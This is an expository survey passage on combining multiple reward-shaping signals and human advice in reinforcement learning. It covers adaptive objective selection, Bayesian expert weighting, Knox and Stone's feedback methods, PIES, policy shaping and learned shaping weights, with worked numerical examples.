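A plain vote gives every signal the same influence in every state. In the pursuit game, closing in on the prey works well from a distance, but once the predators are near, they do better to approach from opposite sides. Brys and colleagues proposed *adaptive objective selection*, in which the agent follows one signal at a time and can switch at every step. Other methods evaluate each signal by how well it predicts returns, or use the main reward to learn which signal to follow in each state.

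### Acting on the clearest estimates

The agent keeps a separate set of Q-values for each signal, learned from the main reward plus that signal, and updates all the sets from the same experience. Before each action, it runs a statistical test on every set to measure how clearly the Q-values separate the actions available in the current state. It then chooses an action using only the set with the clearest separation.

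Q-values alone aren't enough to decide which signal to trust, because a large gap between two of them may reflect only a large scale or noise. The agent also has to measure how much the estimates vary. It can store recent samples of each action's value and compare them with a standard significance test, or it can track a variance for each estimate and calculate how much the bell curves for two estimates overlap. Both options take extra memory.

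When the shaping signals are potential-based, the agent's choice of which to trust can only affect how soon it finds the best policy, because each signal's Q-values rank the actions correctly once they converge.

### The tile-coding version

The version that Brys and colleagues tested needs no extra memory. It uses *tile coding*, which covers the state space with several overlapping grids. Each grid has one tile containing the current state, and a Q-value is the sum of the weights stored for those tiles. The pursuit experiment used 32 grids, so every Q-value was a sum of 32 weights, which the program treated as 32 samples.

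It compared the weights of the actions with a paired t-test. The test is paired because the program subtracts one action's weight from another's on the same tile, which gives n differences for n grids. The test score is

t = average difference ÷ (standard deviation of the differences ÷ √n)

The next table applies this to two signals with four grids each. The entries are the differences between the best and worst action.

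| | Tile 1 | Tile 2 | Tile 3 | Tile 4 | Gap in Q-values | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Second signal | 4 | −2 | 3 | −1 | 4.0 | 0.7 |

The second signal has the larger gap in Q-values, but its tiles give conflicting estimates of which action is better, so the agent follows the first signal. The choice does not depend on the scale of the Q-values, because multiplying all of the second signal's weights by 100 would multiply both the average difference and the standard deviation by 100, leaving t at 0.7.

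The scale of a shaping signal can still matter indirectly. Multiplying the signal by 100 doesn't change the main reward, so the Q-values don't just grow a hundredfold. If the signal is wrong, the agent takes longer to correct its Q-values using the main reward.

The weights are also not independent measurements. One update changes all of an action's active weights by the same amount, and they differ only because each tile also covers other nearby states. A high score therefore means that experience in neighbouring states favours the same action. In a fresh table, a single update to one action would leave the differences with no spread, so the formula would give an infinite score.

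### The pursuit experiment

Brys and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times, with 1,000 episodes per run and at most 5,000 steps per episode. The predators acted on the selected estimates while they learned, so the method, unlike the mountain-car ensemble, also guided exploration.

The table gives the total number of steps over all of training, so lower is better. The normalised potentials have similar ranges.

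| Shaping | Normalised | Unnormalised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 211,637 | 211,581 |
| Closeness to the prey | 131,136 | 480,046 |
| Angle between the predators | 210,428 | 242,694 |
| Separation of the predators | 251,679 | 1,368,830 |
| Weighted sum | 151,763 | 202,852 |
| Adaptive selection | 125,668 | 134,494 |

With normalised signals, selection took 17 percent fewer steps than the equally weighted sum, but only 4 percent fewer than closeness alone. By the end of training, selection needed 88 steps per capture and closeness needed 90. A designer who guessed that closeness was the best signal would have lost little by using it alone. Even with tuned weights, the sum did not outperform closeness alone, so the researchers concluded that the weights would have to vary from state to state.

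The unnormalised results support selection more strongly. Without normalisation, the two distance signals outweighed the main reward. Predators with the separation signal alone still needed 1,257 steps per capture at the end of training, compared with 117 without shaping. Selecting among the same oversized signals took only 7 percent more steps than selecting among normalised ones. The weighted sum did far worse than selection, even though its weights compensated for the different ranges.

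The researchers also recorded which signal the predators followed. The predators used closeness most when the prey was far away and separation most at middle distances. Near the prey they mostly used the angle signal, especially when both predators were on the same side of it. Nobody had programmed this pattern, which is a sensible way to hunt.

The comparison did not include a predator that picked a signal at random in each state, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the confidence test. Brys, Van Moffaert and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Objective Selection for Correlated Objectives in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, included random selection in a simpler test. An agent crossed a 100-by-100 grid using two signals that rewarded steps towards the goal and penalised steps away from it. The signals differed in scale, and the amount of noise in each depended on the agent's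 location. Two versions of adaptive selection learned faster than random selection and faster than a sum of the signals with the best fixed weights. But neither signal favoured the wrong direction, so the less noisy signal was always the better guide.

### The traffic experiment

Brys and colleagues also tested selection in the traffic-light simulation, with the delay and throughput rewards as the two signals. Every two seconds, each learner decided whether to switch its lights. It based this decision on how long ago it had made its last two switches and how the queues in the red and green directions compared.

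Adaptive selection finished with an average delay of 38.6 seconds, compared with 38.8 for the weighted sum and 38.9 for the delay reward alone. Over the whole of training, it accumulated about 1 percent less delay than the weighted sum and 4 percent less than the delay reward. These gains are small, but adaptive selection didn't need the tuned weights that the weighted sum did.

In one run, after learning had settled, the learners unexpectedly followed the throughput estimates more than 70 percent of the time, although throughput had performed much worse than delay when each was used alone. They relied on throughput most when the queue in the green direction was longer, and in some of those situations they always followed it. Delay had more influence when the queues were balanced or the red queue was longer, which makes sense because cars waiting at a red light quickly build up delay.

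A signal that trains a learner badly may still be informative in some states. These learners used SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that estimates the value of the policy the agent is following. A learner trained on throughput alone estimates the value of its own poor policy, whereas under adaptive selection the throughput estimates are for the better policy that both signals produced. This may be why those estimates became more useful, though the experiment did not test that.

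### Clear estimates can be wrong

Brys and colleagues define confidence as an estimate of how likely the Q-values are to be correct, but their test measures only how consistently those values separate the actions, so a signal that is consistently wrong can still score well. For example, if a designer reverses the sign of a potential, the first updates from an empty table produce the same numbers with the opposite sign. With two actions, the test score is unchanged, but the agent now prefers the worse action.

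The same problem arises when the prey is directly between the two predators, because closeness and separation then favour opposite moves by the same margin. Closeness favours the right move in that position, but the test cannot establish this from the shaping rewards alone.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related problem in which several people compare pairs of an agent's attempts. The method learns a reward function and a trust value for each person. It largely ignores people whose trust value is near zero and reverses the answers of those with a negative value. But switching the signs of the reward function and every trust value would fit the answers equally well, so the method needs most of the people to be reliable. When they were, it found the correct sign in about 99 percent of synthetic tests.

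Every set of Q-values includes the main reward, so experience corrects a set that prefers the wrong action. The gap between its action values shrinks to zero and then reverses, which makes the set less clear before it becomes right. A set that was right from the start doesn't go through this phase. In the dead-end example, the learner with a misleading potential of 20 preferred the dead end by 9.0, 6.7 and 4.1 in rounds 1 to 3, while the unshaped learner's preference for the correct path was 0, 2.3 and 4.5. If the two sets were equally noisy, an agent that followed the clearer one would switch to the correct path in round 3, whereas the misled learner on its own didn't switch until round 6.

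This correction depends on the agent reaching the main reward. Before the first capture, the unshaped Q-values are all zero and don't distinguish between actions, so the agent follows some shaping signal even if all of them are wrong. It may then avoid the experience that would correct its mistake.

The experiments suggest that the problem was manageable with the signals tested. The unnormalised separation signal performed very badly on its own, and selection mostly avoided the damage. But that signal is useful in some positions, and neither experiment included one that was wrong everywhere. The results therefore support using the test to choose among signals that are each reliable in part of the task, but provide little evidence about whether it can detect a consistently bad one.

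### Weighing experts by how well they predict returns

Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Experts*, treat each potential as an expert's prediction of the return from every state. The agent starts with a weight for each expert, raises the weights of those whose predictions match its experience, and trains with the pooled potential

Φ(s) = w₁Φ₁(s) + w₂Φ₂(s) + … + w_NΦ_N(s)

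The method is Bayesian, meaning that it represents uncertainty about the weights as a probability distribution and revises the distribution after each observation. Suppose the agent observes a return d from state s. The evidence eᵢ for expert i is the height at d of a bell curve centred on Φᵢ(s), with a width taken from the variation in past returns. Each expert then receives a share of the credit:

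shareᵢ = wᵢeᵢ ÷ (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_Ne_N)

new wᵢ = (n × old wᵢ + shareᵢ) ÷ (n + 1)

The larger n is, the less each observed return changes the weights. For example, two experts might have weights of 0.5 each, with n = 2. They predict returns of 9 and 5, the observed return is 8, and the bell curves have a standard deviation of 2. The first expert's evidence is 2.7 times the second's, so it gets 73 percent of the credit, and its weight rises to (2 × 0.5 + 0.73) ÷ 3, or about 0.58.

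The exact distribution becomes more complicated with every observation, so Gimelfarb and colleagues replace it each time with a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard distribution over sets of weights that add up to 1. They choose the Dirichlet distribution that has the same average weights as the exact one and the same spread for one expert's weight. Matching the spread also sets the new n. The computation per update grows only in proportion to the number of experts.

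The program changes the weights between episodes, so the shaping within each episode is ordinary potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the best policy. This does not guarantee that the weights converge, and Gimelfarb and colleagues left it to future work to prove when that happens.

One test of the method used a five-by-five grid where the agent had to collect flags in order. The five experts were the optimal value function, a sensible guess, a potential of zero everywhere, random numbers between −20 and 20, and the optimal value function with its sign reversed. With Q-learning, SARSA and DQN, the method gave most of the weight to the optimal value function and performed almost as well as with that expert alone. In cart-pole, the experts included a rule based on the pole's angle, a previously trained network and that network's negative, and pooling them also sped up learning.

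These bad experts were easy to detect. In the grid task the true values are negative, so the reversed expert wrongly predicted positive returns. But a potential can predict returns fairly accurately and still mislead the agent. Suppose two neighbouring states are worth 9 and 10, and one expert rates them at −11 and −10 while another rates them at 10 and 9. The first expert is off only by a constant, so it ranks the states correctly, while the second would send the agent the wrong way. The Bayesian update still gives the second expert almost all the weight, because its numbers are closer to the observed returns. The method therefore depends on the level and scale of the potentials, a dependence that adaptive selection largely avoids.

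Similar reasoning applies to an adviser who suggests actions. In *Learning to Trust* (2025), agents that took suggestions without considering their quality did worse as the quality fell. Agents that kept beliefs over five possible levels of reliability did about as well as agents that knew the true level.

### Trust that depends on the state

The 2018 method uses one set of weights for the whole task, so it can't learn to follow one expert far from the prey and another close to it. *Two-level Q-learning* (Li, Wei and Kudenko, 2019) rates each adviser separately in each state. Its advisers recommend actions instead of supplying potentials. The agent keeps one table of Q-values for actions and another for advisers, and usually follows the adviser with the highest rating. After each step, the updated Q-value of the action taken becomes the rating of every adviser that recommended it. The agent's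 own policy is rated too, so the agent can stop taking advice once its own policy has the highest rating.

An adviser's rating here depends on the main reward its actions lead to, so an adviser that is consistently wrong gains nothing from its consistency. In one test, three advisers each knew the way through one third of a maze and moved at random elsewhere. The agent learned faster than both plain Q-learning and an earlier method for learning from demonstrations. Adding advisers improved its performance, even though they contradicted each other more often.

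Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these ratings measure the value of taking one step on an adviser's recommendation and then following the agent's own policy. That policy is poor early in training, so even an excellent adviser may get a low rating just when the agent needs advice most. Their method instead estimates the value of continuing to follow the same adviser.

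It also starts with something close to a vote. When several advisers recommend the same action, the action's score is the highest of their ratings plus the sum of their other ratings divided by the number of visits to the state. Suppose two advisers rated 5 and 4 recommend one action and an adviser rated 6 recommends another. On the first visit, the pair's action scores 9 and beats the other's 6, but by the tenth its score has fallen to 5.4 and the single adviser's action wins. The agent gradually stops consulting advisers, which gives it a chance to recover from bad advice.

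*Contextual Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning Domains via Deep Mixtures-of-Experts* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee, 2020) also uses state-dependent weights, in this case to build a shaping signal. The method starts with policies learned on several related tasks and a model of how each task's states change. A neural network learns to give more weight to the models that best predict what happens around the current state. The potential of an action is the total weight of the source policies that recommend it. The agent can learn these weights before it has earned any reward, because they depend only on how the environment responds to its actions. But the policy paired with an accurate model is useful only if its task had similar goals to the new one, which the method assumes.

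One test of this used a maze with four rooms, where each source task had the correct layout of only one room. Shaping with any single source policy failed to converge within 200,000 steps, while an agent using the combined signal learned faster than with any other method tested. The combined signal also did best in a cart-pole task with slippery and rough patches and in a simulated moon landing.

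Gimelfarb and colleagues state that this shaping preserves the best policy, but their potential depends on the action and changes during training. An earlier framework, dynamic potential-based advice, also had both features, and Bahrpeyma reports that later work found the argument that it preserves the best policy incorrect.

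## How is human advice combined with the main reward?

Few people could write down a potential for every state of a task, as the experts in Gimelfarb and colleagues' method do. Watching the agent and reacting is easier. A trainer can praise or blame what the agent has just done, recommend an action, demonstrate the task, or pick the better of two attempts. Programs usually use these comparisons to train a reward model, which often replaces the main reward instead of adding to it.

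A trainer has to know the right action to recommend or demonstrate it, but only has to recognise it to give praise. *CueLearner* (2025) proposes a middle ground called *relative feedback*, in which the trainer picks from a few options to tell the agent how to change its action, for example by steering further left.

### Why praise is not a reward

A simple method counts praise as +1 and blame as −1 and adds them to the main reward. However, *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) explains why the two signals differ. In chess, the main reward is zero until the game ends, so it contains little information, but it is flawless because it defines the task. A trainer's praise for a single move is much more informative, but trainers make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards.

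Praise is informative because the trainer has already thought about where the move leads, so it is closer to a Q-value than to a reward. If a trainer praises every move on a ten-move route because each one leads to the goal, adding up the praise counts the benefit of reaching the goal ten times. An agent that retraces its steps can collect the praise again.

In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the problem on a 20-by-20 grid. The agent started in the top left corner, the goal was in the bottom right, and the advice was a reward of 1 for every move right or down. At their discount factor of 0.99, the advice rewards along a direct route of 38 moves have a discounted total of about 32. Moving right and then left forever earns an advice reward on every second step, for a discounted total of 1 / (1 − 0.99²),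 or about 50. When the researchers added the advice directly to the main reward, the agent got worse over 100 episodes as it discovered such loops. A trainer pressing buttons has no reason to balance praise and blame precisely enough to prevent such loops.

### Eight ways to use a trainer's feedback

Knox and Stone had earlier developed TAMER, a system that learns to predict how much a trainer would praise action a in state s, written Ĥ(s, a). A TAMER agent ignores the main reward and takes the action with the highest predicted praise. It learns quickly, but ordinary reinforcement learners often overtake it later.

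To get both advantages, they gave a finished model Ĥ to a SARSA learner in mountain car and compared eight ways of using it. They used two models from a group of 19 trainers, one typical and one the best. The last column covers learners whose Q-values started low, which suited most of the methods, and compares their total reward over 500 episodes with that of an unaided learner.

| Method | How the learner uses Ĥ | Total reward |
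|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward shaping | Adds wĤ to the reward | Better |
| 2. Extra feature | Adds Ĥ to the inputs of the Q-function | Worse |
| 3. Initial values | Trains the Q-values to match Ĥ before starting | Mixed |
| 4. Q augmentation | Adds cĤ to the Q-values everywhere, including in updates | Better |
| 5. Extra action | Adds the option "do what Ĥ favours" | Mixed |
| 6. Action biasing | Adds wĤ to the Q-values only when choosing an action | Best |
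| 7. Control sharing | Takes the action Ĥ favours with probability p | Second best |
| 8. Potential | Uses the highest Ĥ in each state as that state's potential | Little change |

Only action biasing and control sharing earned more in total than simply obeying the best trainer's model. Action biasing chooses

a = argmax [Q(s, a) + wĤ(s, a)]

where w falls by 2 percent after every episode. Suppose the correct Q-values of two actions are 4.0 and 4.5, but the trainer's model predicts praise of 1 for the first and −1 for the second. With w = 1, the totals are 5.0 and 3.5, so the agent follows the trainer. After 69 episodes, w is below 0.25 and the agent takes the better action. Its Q-values come from the main reward alone, so it has nothing to unlearn. An agent that received the praise as reward would have to remove it from its Q-values first.

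Part of the advantage of methods 1, 6 and 7 may come from fading the trainer's influence, which the other methods did not do. Knox and Stone list slow, smooth fading among the features associated with good performance. Because the potential performed weakly, they suggested that feedback mainly indicates which action is better in a state, rather than which states are better.

*Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) followed up the four best methods from their earlier work, adding cart-pole as a second task and testing a range of weights. Action biasing and control sharing beat both the unaided learner and the trainer's model on both tasks, in total reward and in final performance. Q augmentation came next. In cart-pole, adding the feedback to the reward made no significant difference, even at the best weight tested. Methods did better the more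 directly they changed the choice of action and worse the more they interfered with the learning update.

The evidence comes from two small tasks and very few trainers, and one of the researchers trained the cart-pole model. The reward-shaping method simply added the human signal to the main reward, so its poor results are not evidence against potential-based shaping in general.

In both studies, the human finished training the agent before reinforcement learning began. The 2012 paper adds a version in which the trainer can give feedback at any time. The trainer's influence rises in the parts of the task that have recently received feedback and slowly declines elsewhere.

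### Potentials for actions

Advice about actions can still have a potential-based form. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed *look-ahead advice*, which gives a potential Φ(s, a) to each action in each state and pays

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. As with any potential that depends on the action, the agent has to add it back to the shaped Q-values Q′ when it chooses:

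a = argmax [Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a)]

Without this correction, good advice can lead the agent to the wrong move, as in the three-cell task. From B, entering the goal is worth 10 and going back to A is worth 8.1. Suppose an adviser correctly recommends the goal by giving that move a potential of 3. The move's shaped Q-value falls to 7, while the Q-value for going back stays at 8.1, so an agent that picks the higher shaped value goes back to A. If the agent adds the 3 back before choosing, it enters the goal.

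Knox and Stone note that look-ahead advice with Ĥ as its potential is equivalent to Q augmentation, at least in tasks with finite tables and for agents that respond only to differences between Q-values. In their tests, Q augmentation did better than the plain sum but worse than action biasing, so the potential-based form seems to be a safer way to use feedback but not the most effective one.

### Demonstrations as potentials

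A recorded demonstration also says which action someone took in which state, so it fits naturally into a potential of this kind. One approach, Gaussian shaping, measures similarity between states with a bell curve:

Φ(s, a) = the highest value of exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance from s to a state where the demonstrator took action a, and σ sets how quickly the advice weakens with distance. The potential is 1 at the demonstrated state, 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.01 at 3σ. If the demonstrator never took the action, its potential is 0. Far from every demonstration, the agent gets no guidance and must rely on the main reward.

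Because the potential stays fixed and the agent adds it back when choosing actions, a poor demonstration can slow learning but can't change the best policy. In experiments by Brys and colleagues, shaping from demonstrations learned much faster than HAT, an earlier algorithm, needed significantly fewer demonstrations, and was more robust to poor ones.

*Reward Shaping by Demonstration* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2015) compared Gaussian shaping with a method that first infers the reward the demonstrator seems to have been pursuing, using cart-pole, mountain car and Puddle World. Gaussian shaping sped up learning by capturing local information, but inferring the reward could be more resilient to bad demonstrations. A plausible reason is that copying individual actions also copies individual mistakes, whereas the inferred reward is fitted to the demonstrations as a whole.

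### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

Potentials are awkward for an adviser who thinks in terms of rewards. Suppose an adviser wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from the first state to the second and the agent repeats it there, the agent receives γ × 1 − 1, which is zero or slightly negative, instead of the positive reward the adviser intended.

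Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to let the adviser specify the reward directly and have the program find a matching potential. Call the advice reward A(s, a). While the agent learns its Q-values, it also learns a second table with A's sign reversed:

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[−A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)]

The shaping reward uses successive versions of this table:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a)

Once the table converges, Φ(s, a) equals −A(s, a) plus γ times the average Φ(s′, a′). Rearranging this gives F equal to A on average, so the agent receives the reward that the adviser specified. The method is called *dynamic potential-based advice*. On the 20-by-20 grid, it significantly sped up learning with the same advice that had trapped the other agent. It also beat three other forms of shaping in cart-pole.

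The paper argued that the best policy was safe as well. According to its derivation, shaping lowers the Q-values by the starting potential Φ₀, so an agent whose table started at zero could pick the highest shaped Q-value as usual. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, by Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan herself, found the error. The sum telescopes back to the potential at the time of the visit, not to the potential at the start of training:

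Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a)

For a fixed policy, −Φ(s, a) converges to the expected total discounted advice. The shaped Q-value is then the main return plus the advice return. An agent that maximises it has the same objective as one that receives the advice as plain reward, so the method still has the problem it was meant to solve.

Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a two-by-two grid with γ = 0.3, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and a bad adviser who gave a reward of 1 for each move away from it. When the two rewards are added, an agent next to the goal gets a discounted return of 1 for entering it, but 1 / (1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10, for moving away and back forever. The agents did not learn the best policy, and more exploration didn't help. Nobody had noticed this failure because the original tests used helpful advice, which had helped the agents learn faster.

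The obvious fix is to add the current Φₜ back when choosing an action. This restored the best policy even with the bad adviser. But with a good adviser, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Steady praise makes the entries in Φ more and more negative, so the value the agent adds back is more negative than the values that shaped its earlier rewards. The correction therefore discourages the recommended actions.

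### Advice that fades

Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, *policy invariant explicit shaping* or PIES, leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the main reward and Φ from the advice, and combines them only when it acts:

a = argmax [Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)]

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/K after each episode, reaching 0 after K episodes, after which the agent acts on the main reward alone. This method is similar to Knox and Stone's action biasing, except that −Φ predicts all the advice that will follow an action, while Ĥ predicts only the immediate praise.

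PIES found the best policy with the bad adviser and sped up learning with good advice on the two-by-two grid, the large grid and cart-pole. However, the experimenters chose K knowing how good the advice was. On the two-by-two grid, they set K to 5 episodes for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one, but a designer who knew that the advice was bad would not use it at all.

Satsangi and Behboudian (2023), in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need for this knowledge. At the start of each episode, the agent chooses whether to follow the advice or its own policy, and it uses the episode's return to inform later choices. Standard rules for such choices assume that each option has a fixed average return. Early in training, even a mediocre adviser does much better than the agent's own policy, so these rules can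 keep choosing the adviser and give that policy too little chance to improve.

The simplest method follows the adviser half the time and the agent's own policy the other half until the agent's average return exceeds the adviser's, then drops the adviser for good. It never drops the agent's own policy, so the agent can still learn the best one. The switch can come late because the average includes the agent's early failures. Suppose following the advice always returns 0.8 and the agent's own policy improves steadily from 0 to 1 over 100 of its own episodes. The policy overtakes the adviser after 80 of them, but its average doesn't pass 0.8 until episode 250. Two other methods estimate each option's total return over the remaining episodes, assuming that returns never fall with practice. In tests ranging from a simple navigation task to the video game Pong, all three methods used good advice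 and recovered from bad advice.

### Praise as evidence about the best action

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, stop treating feedback as a quantity. In their algorithm, Advise, the labels "right" and "wrong" are evidence about which action is best. Let Δ(s, a) be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, and let C be the trainer's *consistency*, the probability that a label is correct. If each state has only one best action, the labels imply that action a is best with a probability proportional to

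π_F(a) ∝ C^Δ(s, a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for the other actions)

The agent also works out from its own experience how likely each action is to be best, which gives a second set of probabilities, π_R. It then multiplies the two:

π(a) ∝ π_R(a) × π_F(a)

Suppose an agent estimates from experience that one action has a 20 percent chance of being best and another has an 80 percent chance. A trainer with C = 0.8 has labelled the first action "right" twice and has not labelled the second. The labels contribute 0.8² = 0.64 for the first action and 0.2² = 0.04 for the second. Multiplying these by the estimates from experience gives 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128 and 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032, so the agent takes the first action 80 percent of the time. The labels would have no effect if C were 0.5, and would count against the first action if C were 0.2.

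This removes the problem of scale, because nobody has to decide how many points a "right" is worth. Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three of Knox and Stone's methods in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated trainer. In the next table, 0 means no improvement on an unaided learner over 300 episodes and 1 means the highest possible total reward. Perfect feedback covered every action and was always right, while flawed feedback covered half the actions and was right 80 percent of the time.

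| Method | Pac-Man, perfect | Frogger, perfect | Pac-Man, flawed | Frogger, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

Advise did best in three of the four cases. With less consistent feedback in Pac-Man, the other three methods did worse than the unaided learner, while Advise did about as well. But the comparison favours Advise, because the experimenters gave it the true value of C and tuned the other methods only for perfect feedback. Control sharing, one of the two best methods in Knox and Stone's experiments with human trainers, came last in this comparison.

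Advise assumes that the trainer knows the right answer and that errors are random, but a trainer with a misconception repeats the same mistake. Every "right" label at C = 0.8 multiplies the odds in favour of an action by 4, so ten mistaken labels multiply them by about a million. The trainer's influence doesn't fade as it does in PIES, so the main reward may take a very long time to outweigh such a mistake.

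Other methods use confidence to decide how much the advice counts. The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) describes an agent that chooses between its own action and the recommended one according to its confidence in each. In *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024), advisers say how uncertain they are, and this determines how far their advice shifts the agent's policy before learning starts.

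### Several advisers who disagree

The multiplication rule extends to several trainers, provided that the program can work out how reliable each one is. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used four simulated trainers whose labels were right 90, 80, 60 and 30 percent of the time. Suppose two actions are equally likely to be best. The first trainer labels one of them "right" and the other three label it "wrong". The odds that it is best are

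9 × 1/4 × 2/3 × 7/3 = 3.5

which is a probability of 78 percent. A majority vote would reject the action by three to one. The fourth trainer's objection counts in the action's favour, because someone who is wrong 70 percent of the time is as informative as someone who is right 70 percent of the time.

The program has to learn each trainer's reliability during training. It alternates between estimating which actions are best, given the labels and the current reliability estimates, and updating those reliabilities according to how well each trainer agrees with the estimated best actions. For each state, it starts from the policy it has learned from the main reward. This could help with the ambiguity that Hosseini and colleagues describe, in which reversing every trainer's estimated reliability fits the labels equally well, because the main reward provides independent evidence about which trainers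 are right.

Erskine and colleagues first tested the estimation in Pac-Man. Agents that assumed a consistency of 0.8 did poorly when the true value was 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, while agents that estimated the consistency did well throughout. When the assumed value was correct, agents that used it directly did best.

They then added a rule for choosing which actions to ask the trainers about. After each episode, it selects those for which the agent's quality estimates are most uncertain. One test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes in which the agent decides when to give insulin and how much. The table shows the percentage of time that blood glucose stayed in the target range during training.

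| Simulated patient | No advice | Random questions | Questions about uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| Adolescent | 45.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Adult | 60.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 |

Most of the gain came from having advice at all, and choosing which questions to ask added another 5 to 8 percentage points. In a taxi game with many acceptable routes, choosing the questions made almost no difference. The experiments did not compare the reliability estimates with a plain vote among the four trainers, so they don't show how much the estimates contributed.

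The simulated trainers also had advantages that people would not. Their correct labels came from an agent that had already learned the task, and their mistakes were random. Random mistakes mainly slow learning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025), the agent's policy converged more slowly when a larger share of the ratings was replaced with random ones. Shared mistakes are harder to correct, because if three of four trainers have the same misconception, their agreement may lead the program to treat them as reliable and the fourth as unreliable. Erskine and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

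Programs can also give the advice. In *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (2021), an artificial adviser gives guidance in ordinary language instead of the trainer's labels used in policy shaping. The paper argues that language should help the agent apply one piece of advice to many states.

A language model could label far more actions than a person would, but the multiplication rule treats every label as independent evidence. Ten answers from one model about the same action would probably share the same error, so the agent would become far too confident in them. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* uses the safer method of turning the model's judgements into a potential.

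## Can the main reward choose and weight the signals during training?

Satsangi and Behboudian's agents used the return from each episode to decide when to stop following an adviser. A program can similarly use the main return to control shaping signals. It can adjust their weights to raise that return, give more training to the candidate signals that raise it most, or require the agent to keep it above a set minimum while collecting the extra reward.

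### Learning the weights

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, multiply the shaping signal f by a weight z that can differ for every state and action:

r(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a)

Training has two levels. The inner level trains the policy on this total. The outer level adjusts z to increase the main reward that the resulting policy earns, not counting f. With several signals, each gets its own weight.

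The difficulty is that z affects the main return only through the policy, so the program has to estimate how a different weight would have changed the policy. Suppose an agent chooses between a good action with a main reward of 1 and a bad one with a main reward of 0, and currently picks each half the time. A wrong signal pays −1 for the good action and 0 for the bad one. The inner update changes the agent's preference for the good action in proportion to the difference between the two total rewards, which is

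(1 − z) − 0 = 1 − z

At z = 1 the agent learns nothing. A slightly lower z would have moved its preference towards the good action and raised the main return, so the outer update lowers z. The same reasoning applies at z = 0, so the weight becomes negative. At z = −1 the difference is 2, and the wrong signal doubles the speed of learning.

Hu and colleagues tried three ways of estimating this effect in a neural network. The first feeds the weights into the policy as an extra input, so the program can calculate directly how the policy responds to them. The second differentiates through the latest policy update, as in the example. The third also carries forward the effects of earlier updates, which takes more computation.

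They tested the methods in cart-pole with PPO. The main reward was −1 for dropping the pole, and episodes lasted at most 200 steps. With a helpful signal, learning the weights made little difference, because simply adding the signal also brought the agent close to 200 steps in the version with discrete actions. Without shaping, PPO reached 170 steps.

The researchers then penalised the agent for every action that brought the pole closer to upright. Agents that added this signal directly to the reward did poorly throughout, as did agents that used dynamic potential-based advice. Both methods that differentiate through policy updates learned negative weights. They reached about 180 steps with continuous actions, close to unshaped PPO, and did better than unshaped PPO with discrete actions. A fresh policy trained with the finished weights learned faster still, but obtaining those weights required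 the whole earlier run.

A separate weight for every state and action doesn't always help. When the signal was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, a single learned weight beat all three methods. The single weight did worse when the signal was right for a pole leaning one way and wrong for one leaning the other way.

Such flexible weights also remove the protection of potential-based shaping. In the three-cell task, a potential of 3 at B adds a bonus of 2.7 for moving from A to B and cancels that bonus when the agent leaves. If the program learns a weight of 1 for the first move and 0 for the others, only the one-way bonus remains, which is enough to make looping the best policy. Wherever f isn't zero, z × f can equal any number, so the program can in effect create a new reward function. The outer level can then detect a resulting problem only through the main return.

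### A faster way to run both levels

Training the inner policy to convergence before each weight update would be very slow, and exact formulas for the outer update need second derivatives, which take a lot of computation to estimate. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* and name reward shaping as one use of their method.

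Their program trains two policies side by side. One maximises the current shaped reward. The other does the same but also feels a slight pull towards the outer objective, which in shaping would be the main return. If the reward is a weighted sum of signals, the update for each weight reduces to

change in weight ∝ (signal collected by the second policy) − (signal collected by the first)

For example, if training on the main reward pushes a car to gain more speed and less height, the program raises the weight on speed and lowers the one on height. All the updates run in a single loop, and the policies learn faster than the weights change. According to Bahrpeyma, how quickly a shaping signal can change without destabilising the learner is still an open question in general.

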